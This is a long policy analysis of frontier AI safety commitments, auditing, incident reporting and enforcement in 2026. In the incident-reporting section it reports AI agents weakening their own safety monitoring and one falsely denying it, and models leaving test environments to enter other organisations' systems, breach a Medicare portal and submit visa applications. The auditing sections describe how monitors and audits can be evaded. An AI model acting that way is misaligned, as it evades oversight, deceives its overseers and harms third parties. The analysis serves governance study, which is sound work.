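Williams and Freund, who speak for themselves and not for GovAI, disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options on reaching a threshold without adequate safeguards. It could pause and fall behind. It could use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which it did. They prefer honesty about the constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they had already doubted that it would pause.

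They also welcome the Risk Reports, because no other frontier developer explained in such a structured way why it was going ahead, and because the reports include models that customers never see. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Anthropic would attract much less attention by admitting to high risk in a report and still defending the release than by breaking a promise. It also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and usually decides what to black out.

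Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on what its rivals did, such as a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither would have required a pause. They also say that if collective action is really the problem, the company should push harder for regulation.

They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises and skip the new reports. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that several had weakened their pause pledges by July, but Anthropic's decision can't explain all of this, since OpenAI's clause on rivals predates it.

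### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, but none of the revisions restored the commitment to pause. When it updated its policy page on 2 December, it still listed version 3.4, from 8 July, as the latest.

Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has blacked out part of a public report, but it lets the company share the full text with as few as 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance received it.

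Version 3.4 also clarified the threshold for automated research. If AI tools greatly speed up research, but other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace steady, Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't suggest. But this threshold now determines when the two promises to delay apply, so the pressure Karnofsky described could return.

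Anthropic has met some of its new goals. One was to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026, almost three months early. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get results, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it.

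On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. No rule forced the company to do this, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

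So a developer can act alone, at least briefly. Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week delay is probably too short to count, and delaying a release doesn't stop a company from using the model internally or training the next one.

Amodei thinks a company loses less than it appears to by keeping a safety rule when its rivals do not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. In Game 2, this raises the payoff for being the only company to keep the rule. The account is one executive's recollection, and the approach would work better for a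 practice that demands little of a company than for a long pause.

### Plans to slow down together

Amodei's preferred answer to the competitive problem is to slow everyone down. In a September essay, he proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with employee-like access. He also proposed that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that the essay came about six weeks after the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter and that leaders of rival companies supported it within hours.

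In the second essay, published the day Anthropic announced its delay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and measures to pace frontier development generally. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would add the penalty that Game 1 lacks. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

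Amodei still opposes a general pause because he thinks that developers can build powerful AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so American developers would still compete with rivals that don't have to follow it.

Critics suspect a commercial motive. Trent says the word "frontier" in Amodei's first essay "functions like a moat", protecting the companies already in front. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Leading companies could gain from rules that newcomers find expensive. But a limit on the most powerful models would restrict the leaders first, so its details matter more than who proposed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that Amodei asserts that AI will turn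 out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it.

OpenAI published its own plan on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The plan resembles the if-then commitments that companies already make individually, except that developers would share the thresholds.

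Developers need a common measure to apply a shared threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. The measure is appealing because it is a single number that any developer can calculate.

Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make the model much more capable without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so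 a limit on perplexity would push developers toward reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's objection is serious because verification works in Game 2 only if the developers can tell what counts as keeping the rule. The race model also suggests a danger in publishing capability figures. If the developers never agree on a limit, a company that learns from these figures that it is just behind the leader could be encouraged to cut corners.

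### What competition law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A private pact to release better models more slowly could look like an agreement to restrict supply, and good intentions are not an automatic defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, even though the association argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work.

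On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. To prove such an agreement, American courts generally require more than evidence that companies said or did similar things. The law also largely protects competitors who jointly ask the government for legislation. Public support for a new law therefore carries much less legal risk than a private promise between chief executives to delay their next models.

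Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about this opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify, for example, which test results companies may share, but their guidance would not protect companies from private lawsuits like the subscribers'.

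To reassure each other in Game 2, developers need specific promises and evidence that everyone is keeping them, but a specific, well-monitored promise to delay products is also the easiest kind to attack as a cartel. Companies can reduce that risk by adopting safeguards individually, as Anthropic does with its matching promise, or by following standards that an independent body sets for safety reasons. A law requiring the delay would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with their rivals.

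## How can outsiders tell whether a standard is being followed?

Anyone checking on an AI developer has to ask whether the company followed its rule and whether the rule is strict enough to keep people safe. For example, a flawless audit could find that a model met xAI's limit on dishonesty even though it lied in almost half of the tests. Most monitoring methods are much better for answering one of these questions than the other. They also vary in how much an outsider has to trust the company.

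### What companies publish about themselves

Anyone can read the system cards or model cards that developers publish with new models, as well as Anthropic's Risk Reports, and can easily see when one is late or missing. Sometimes a document contains evidence of a breach, as when xAI published the figure showing that it had exceeded its honesty limit.

If xAI had left that figure out, nobody outside the company could have proved the breach, so companies have a reason to disclose less. Readers also can't rerun the tests or see the ones a company chose not to mention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 and found that system cards often left out the testing method and sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Companies and evaluators also rarely published a substantive threat model, which is an account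 of who might cause harm with a model and how. Without one, readers have little basis for judging whether a safety rule is adequate.

### Checks inside the company

In an internal audit, one group of employees checks the work of the people who build and release models. The auditors can have deeper access than any other reviewers, including to training logs, staff messages and models never released to customers, so they can catch a skipped test or a disabled safeguard. Under Anthropic's policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and staff can report possible violations anonymously, according to Williams and Freund.

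Internal auditors work for the company they are checking, and management decides what to do about their findings. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about letting a company certify itself under commercial pressure. An internal team sees how the models behave, so it may be the first to notice that a rule is too weak, but outsiders learn of the problem only if the company publishes the finding or an employee speaks up. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals suggests that speaking up can be risky.

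### Outside reviews of procedure

An outside reviewer can compare what a company did with the steps it promised to take. The reviewer needs internal documents, records of decisions and interviews with staff, but may never need access to a model. Audits for ISO/IEC 42001 work this way.

Anthropic arranges an annual third-party review of its compliance with its main procedural commitments. The reviewer could check, for example, whether the company published its Risk Reports on time and got the approvals its policy requires. The review doesn't show whether the reports' conclusions are correct. The reviewer also has less to check because Anthropic turned some of its strictest safeguards into recommendations, which a company can't violate.

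According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the public report significantly redacted. The reviewer then assesses, among other things, whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions. Anthropic argues that broader review isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to be a customer.

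### Outside tests of models

Outside testers look for dangerous abilities that the company missed or understated, and for safeguards that fail. Their access affects what they can find. With black-box access, they send requests to a model and read its answers. With white-box access, they can also examine the numbers inside the model. Grey-box access is in between. To learn how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, testers also need a version without safeguards.

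Most evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. Some companies have experimented with giving government institutes more access, including to a model's written reasoning and internal documents. Anthropic and the British institute have also tried a system that lets testers examine a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. So far it has been used only on small models that aren't in commercial use.

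METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that public models could complete some tasks of up to 27 hours. It has also reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. In this kind of review, METR examines the company's argument as well as the model, so it comes closer to assessing whether the precautions are adequate. OpenAI also brought in METR to investigate the July incident.

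Proving that a model is safe is harder than finding a fault in it. Suppose testers try 100 times to get a forbidden answer and never succeed. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 100 would fail (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about 30 times. Test results also go out of date quickly, because companies often update their systems without inviting the testers back.

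Some government testing is hidden from the public. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed in June, provides for classified benchmarks of AI models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, asked the administration to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems. Keeping some tests secret makes sense, because a company could train its model to pass a published test, and a test about weapons might help someone build them. But if the framework is also secret, the public can't know what it means for a model to pass.

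### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose combining these methods in "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts with deep access to confidential information examine a company's safety and security. The auditors would compare the company's conduct with the law and the industry's best practice as well as with its own policy. These outside comparisons would partly test whether the policy is adequate, though even the best practice in a young industry may not be good enough.

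The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1: limited** | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden models |
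| **AAL-2: moderate** | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box, plus samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| **AAL-3: high** | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box, plus continuous monitoring and any process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself |
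| **AAL-4: very high** | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its examples of existing audits, such as METR's sabotage review, reach only AAL-1. In January 2026 the paper estimated that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but both dates were very uncertain. Audit fees are probably small for a company that trains frontier models. Giving auditors access is the greater obstacle, because it could expose the company's secrets to theft or leaks.

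An audit can give an accurate account of what it examined and still mislead people about the company. A developer might show auditors its best-behaved public model while its staff use a riskier one internally. It might give the model new tools a week after the auditors leave. Its product might be well defended while the stored weights are easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

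The lower levels do little to check the practices that Cihon considered hardest to govern, because an AAL-1 audit covers one system and the decisions connected with it. All of a company's activities, including research that may never lead to a product, are in scope by default only at AAL-3.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, and one of the listed organisations insures them, so they could benefit if companies bought more audits. But the paper openly discusses how audits fail. It cites Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting frauds got past their auditors, as examples of what can happen when an auditor earns most of its revenue from a few large clients. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so a specialist AI auditor could hardly avoid depending on a few clients.

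### Who chooses and pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required many polluting plants to hire a certified private auditor, who measured their pollution in three seasons each year and reported it to the regulator. There were safeguards on paper: an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

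The auditors competed on price and leniency. Plants under the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed about half of them under a new system for two years:

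1. Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had picked at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

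The colleges also repeated readings at some of the other plants to measure honesty under the ordinary system. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

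About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Truthful reports might have reduced pollution much less if no one had been ready to act on them.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from no longer letting plants choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat checks.

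AI audits would be harder to check in this way than pollution audits. Two teams with the same instruments should get similar pollution readings, but two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. An industry fund could still pay AI auditors, an independent body could assign them, and a second team could repeat a sample of their tests. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, but only at AAL-3 and above. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be lenient, because the company decides whether to invite it back.

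### The White House Accord

Six developers agreed to outside audits on 29 September 2026, when their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House's later statement lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which have frontier safety frameworks, are not among the six.

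The accord has four commitments, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
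2. **An internal team.** The team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
4. **An independent committee of the board.** The committee receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

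The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement.

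| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and present a dated plan for its technical controls |
| **31 January 2027** | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check that it is complying |

The accord covers training, so unlike most earlier arrangements, it reaches work that no customer sees. But it commits companies only to audits of compliance. An auditor who checks whether controls work as intended can pass a company whose controls are weak by design. The auditor may also start with little to audit against, because each company sets its own minimum standards, and these are due a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor.

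In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that excluded the main risks. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

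Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 and, as the article discloses, sells audits of this kind. The article's suggestion that assessors should have accreditation where appropriate would probably help established firms like Schellman more than a research organisation like METR. But the gaps Desai describes are real, because the quoted commitment says only "independent" and leaves the companies to interpret the word.

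*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Under the four commitments, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the company doesn't have to publish the report or send it to the government. The public might learn only that an audit took place. Each company also hires its own auditor, the same arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

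### Incident reports

Incident reports cover real use as well as tests, so they can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. They can also show that a rule is inadequate even when the company followed it. The company usually has the logs, so outsiders depend on it to notice incidents, recognise which ones are serious and report them promptly.

Several developers disclosed incidents in 2026. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

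OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing cases that embarrass it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. The cases also show a weakness in incident reporting, because a company that relies on automated monitoring may not learn about an agent that has weakened that monitoring.

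In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government wasn't told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay like this can happen because a company is slow to discover what its agent did or slow to tell the victim. Either way, the people responsible for the portal lost about three months in which they could have investigated the breach and fixed the weakness.

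Counts of published incidents are a poor basis for comparing companies' safety. Suppose one company has 20 incidents, detects 18 and publishes all 18. Another has 40, detects 10 and publishes 5. The second company looks safer, although it has twice as many incidents and misses most of them. A company that improves its monitoring will tend to report more incidents, and may attract criticism for it.

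The Trump administration has started to press for faster reporting. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration's task force told AI companies in October to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, and this incident prompted the directive. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". One of them, Emil Michael, is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. But according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Such a system could have alerted the American government to the Medicare breach sooner, but the Australian government would still have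 relied on someone to pass on the warning.

### Monitoring large computing runs

The methods so far mostly rely on information that the developer controls. But training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing, which leaves evidence outside the developer's control. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations. A developer that rents its chips can't easily hide a job of that size from the cloud company that owns them.

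*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for cloud companies to help check compliance. The companies would verify who their customers are, as banks do, keep records of large computing jobs and perhaps cut off customers who break the rules. Some laws already impose duties based on how much computing is used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. An American order that required reports above 10²⁶ operations is no longer in force.

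Computing records could reveal a secret training run, or one that continued during a promised pause. They would be especially useful for the plans to slow down together, where each developer needs evidence about the others. But the records show only that a large job took place, not whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities, protected it from theft, or had adequate safety rules. Developers with their own data centres also keep their own records, so outsiders would need some way to verify the hardware directly. Brundage and colleagues describe this kind of accounting as technically difficult.

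A developer can also obtain a capable model without a large training run, by fine-tuning an existing model or running a smaller one for much longer on each answer. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would normally require 10²⁶ operations in training but might need only 10²⁴ if the model does more computation when people use it. That model would fall below a threshold of 10²⁵.

Ansari examines 20 ways of monitoring and controlling models in use. By Ansari's ratings, 15 of them rely on technology that major providers already run commercially, but none would be adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that ran the models itself and wanted to cheat. A second person checked seven of the ratings, chosen at random, and agreed with five.

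The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, proposes much stricter monitoring in its *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty. The treaty would cover any cluster at least as powerful as 16 H100s, which are advanced Nvidia chips. An international body would track how the chips are used, and a council, initially made up of the United States and China, could approve inspections of suspected violations. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about 50 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. The low threshold would make it much harder to hide a project by splitting it among small sites or using more efficient methods. MIRI says the threshold would exclude most household and personal use, but it would probably still bring many university laboratories and small companies under international monitoring.

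## Who can penalise a company that breaks its own standard?

Auditors, testers and whistleblowers can make it more likely that a company is caught breaking a safety rule, but getting caught has little effect if the company loses nothing afterwards. The penalty has to come from someone else, such as an industry body, a business partner or a government.

### Expulsion, certificates and contracts

An industry association can expel a member, as the American chemical distributors' association did with companies that refused an audit. The main association of frontier developers, the Frontier Model Forum, publishes guidance and does not appear to have expelled anyone. A developer that lost its membership could go on training and selling models.

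Expulsion from a standards body is a stronger penalty when the law requires membership. FINRA, the model for the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were considering in September, can fine a brokerage firm or expel it. Federal law requires most firms that trade for the public to be members, so an expelled firm usually has to close. Without a similar law, the harshest penalty an AI standards body could impose would be public embarrassment.

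Certification bodies can suspend or withdraw a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, though they normally give the company time to correct a fault first. A company that loses its certificate might also lose some of its more cautious corporate customers. No frontier developer appears to have lost one.

A contract gives the other party a right to sue, but the White House and Seoul commitments are not contracts in the ordinary sense, because nobody gave the companies anything in exchange. Courts rarely enforce a one-sided promise to the public. People who lost money because they relied on a specific promise can sometimes recover the money. Most people who relied on Anthropic's pledge to pause took a job or a political position because of it, so they would struggle to put a figure on their loss.

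A business customer could write a developer's safety framework into a purchase contract and sue if the developer broke it. No customer seems to have done so. Customers usually want a new model sooner, so they have little reason to complain that a release came too early.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law in the United States. The FTC (2026) told a Senate committee that it has a broad mandate against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company has broken no other law.

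The United States has no general privacy law for businesses, so websites wrote their own privacy policies, much as AI developers now write their own safety frameworks. In the late 1990s, the FTC began treating false privacy policies as deception.

The largest case began in 2011, when the FTC charged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. Facebook settled without paying a fine, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. But the settlement became a legal order, which banned further misrepresentations and required outside assessments of Facebook's privacy programme every two years for twenty years. In 2019 the FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the order, and the company paid $5 billion.

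A deception case can therefore turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, checked by an outside assessor and backed by a penalty, but only for a company that has already broken a promise. The assessor can also miss problems. In 2017 Facebook's assessor reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively, a year before the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of users.

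The FTC has also pursued dozens of companies that falsely claimed to take part in schemes for transferring personal data from Europe. American businesses joined these schemes voluntarily by certifying that they met certain privacy rules. The FTC could act on the false claim without showing that the company had misused anyone's data. A developer would be in much the same position if it falsely claimed to hold a safety certificate or to have hired an independent auditor under the White House Accord, even though the accord has no penalties of its own.

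Deception law fits promises about safety research less well than it fits privacy policies, which concern the customer's own data. A promise about tests on an unreleased model may not affect anyone's decision to buy, which is a legal version of Cihon's problem of the missing customer. The FTC could argue that some businesses choose a developer for its reputation for safety, but it would need evidence that the specific promise mattered to them.

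Companies can also withdraw a promise openly. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' information, rented it out, and then changed its policy to allow this. The FTC objected to applying the new policy to information collected under the old one. A company that changes its policy on future AI models has not collected anything comparable under the old policy. Anthropic announced and explained the removal of its pause commitment, so the removal would probably be hard to challenge as deception.

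### The 2026 subpoenas

The FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, as Curi first reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said the agency was gathering information about potential consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, a person familiar with the matter told Axios (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026). The person said the FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and to make executives testify. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

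The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. It took a similar approach in an earlier investigation of OpenAI, which became public in 2023. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC asked for all of OpenAI's public statements about its products' abilities, limitations and risks, and for any research into how consumers understood them.

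The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has broken no promise. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. This power might apply to incidents in which AI agents broke into the systems of organisations that had never dealt with the developer, if the FTC could show enough harm to consumers.

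A subpoena demands evidence without making an accusation, and the FTC has not announced charges against OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. If it does, the investigation alone would be a larger penalty than most private ones.

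### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Failing to follow it is a violation, with no need to show that anyone was misled. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes the same approach. Its current text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced an earlier version before the Act took effect.

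| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| **Who must have a framework** | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | The same |
| **Required content** | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical incident** | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
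| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| **Who can sue over a broken framework** | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| **Detailed rules** | No agency can add to the required content | The Department of Financial Services can make rules |

In both states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The ten topics include thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and internal governance. A developer must also publish a report with a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, although both Acts excuse a reasonable statement made in good faith.

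Unlike most market incentives, these laws cover some work that never leads to a sale. A developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months. The public can't see the summaries, because both Acts exempt them from public records law.

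The California fine is small for companies of this size. Gallagher reported early in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, it earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. Even if the attorney general caught and fined every breach, the fine alone would deter a company only when complying cost less than $1 million. If delaying a model for a week cost Anthropic 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose about $3.8 million, so it would save money by breaking the rule and paying the fine. A court finding that a company broke the law could also hurt it in other ways, for example with customers, investors and staff.

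As of early December 2026, the attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. The best-known possible violation is the one the Midas Project alleged over GPT-5.3-Codex, but no court has ruled on it. Only the state government can bring a case under the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

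SB 53 also did not cover the most prominent incident of its first year, the July hack by OpenAI's models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring can count without causing injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

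New York amended its law to cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor, Kathy Hochul, had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In return for the smaller fines, New York will have a dedicated office in its financial regulator, which California lacks. Large developers must register with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and they pay for its work. Davis Polk notes that a company that fails to file or pay can be penalised $1,000 a day.

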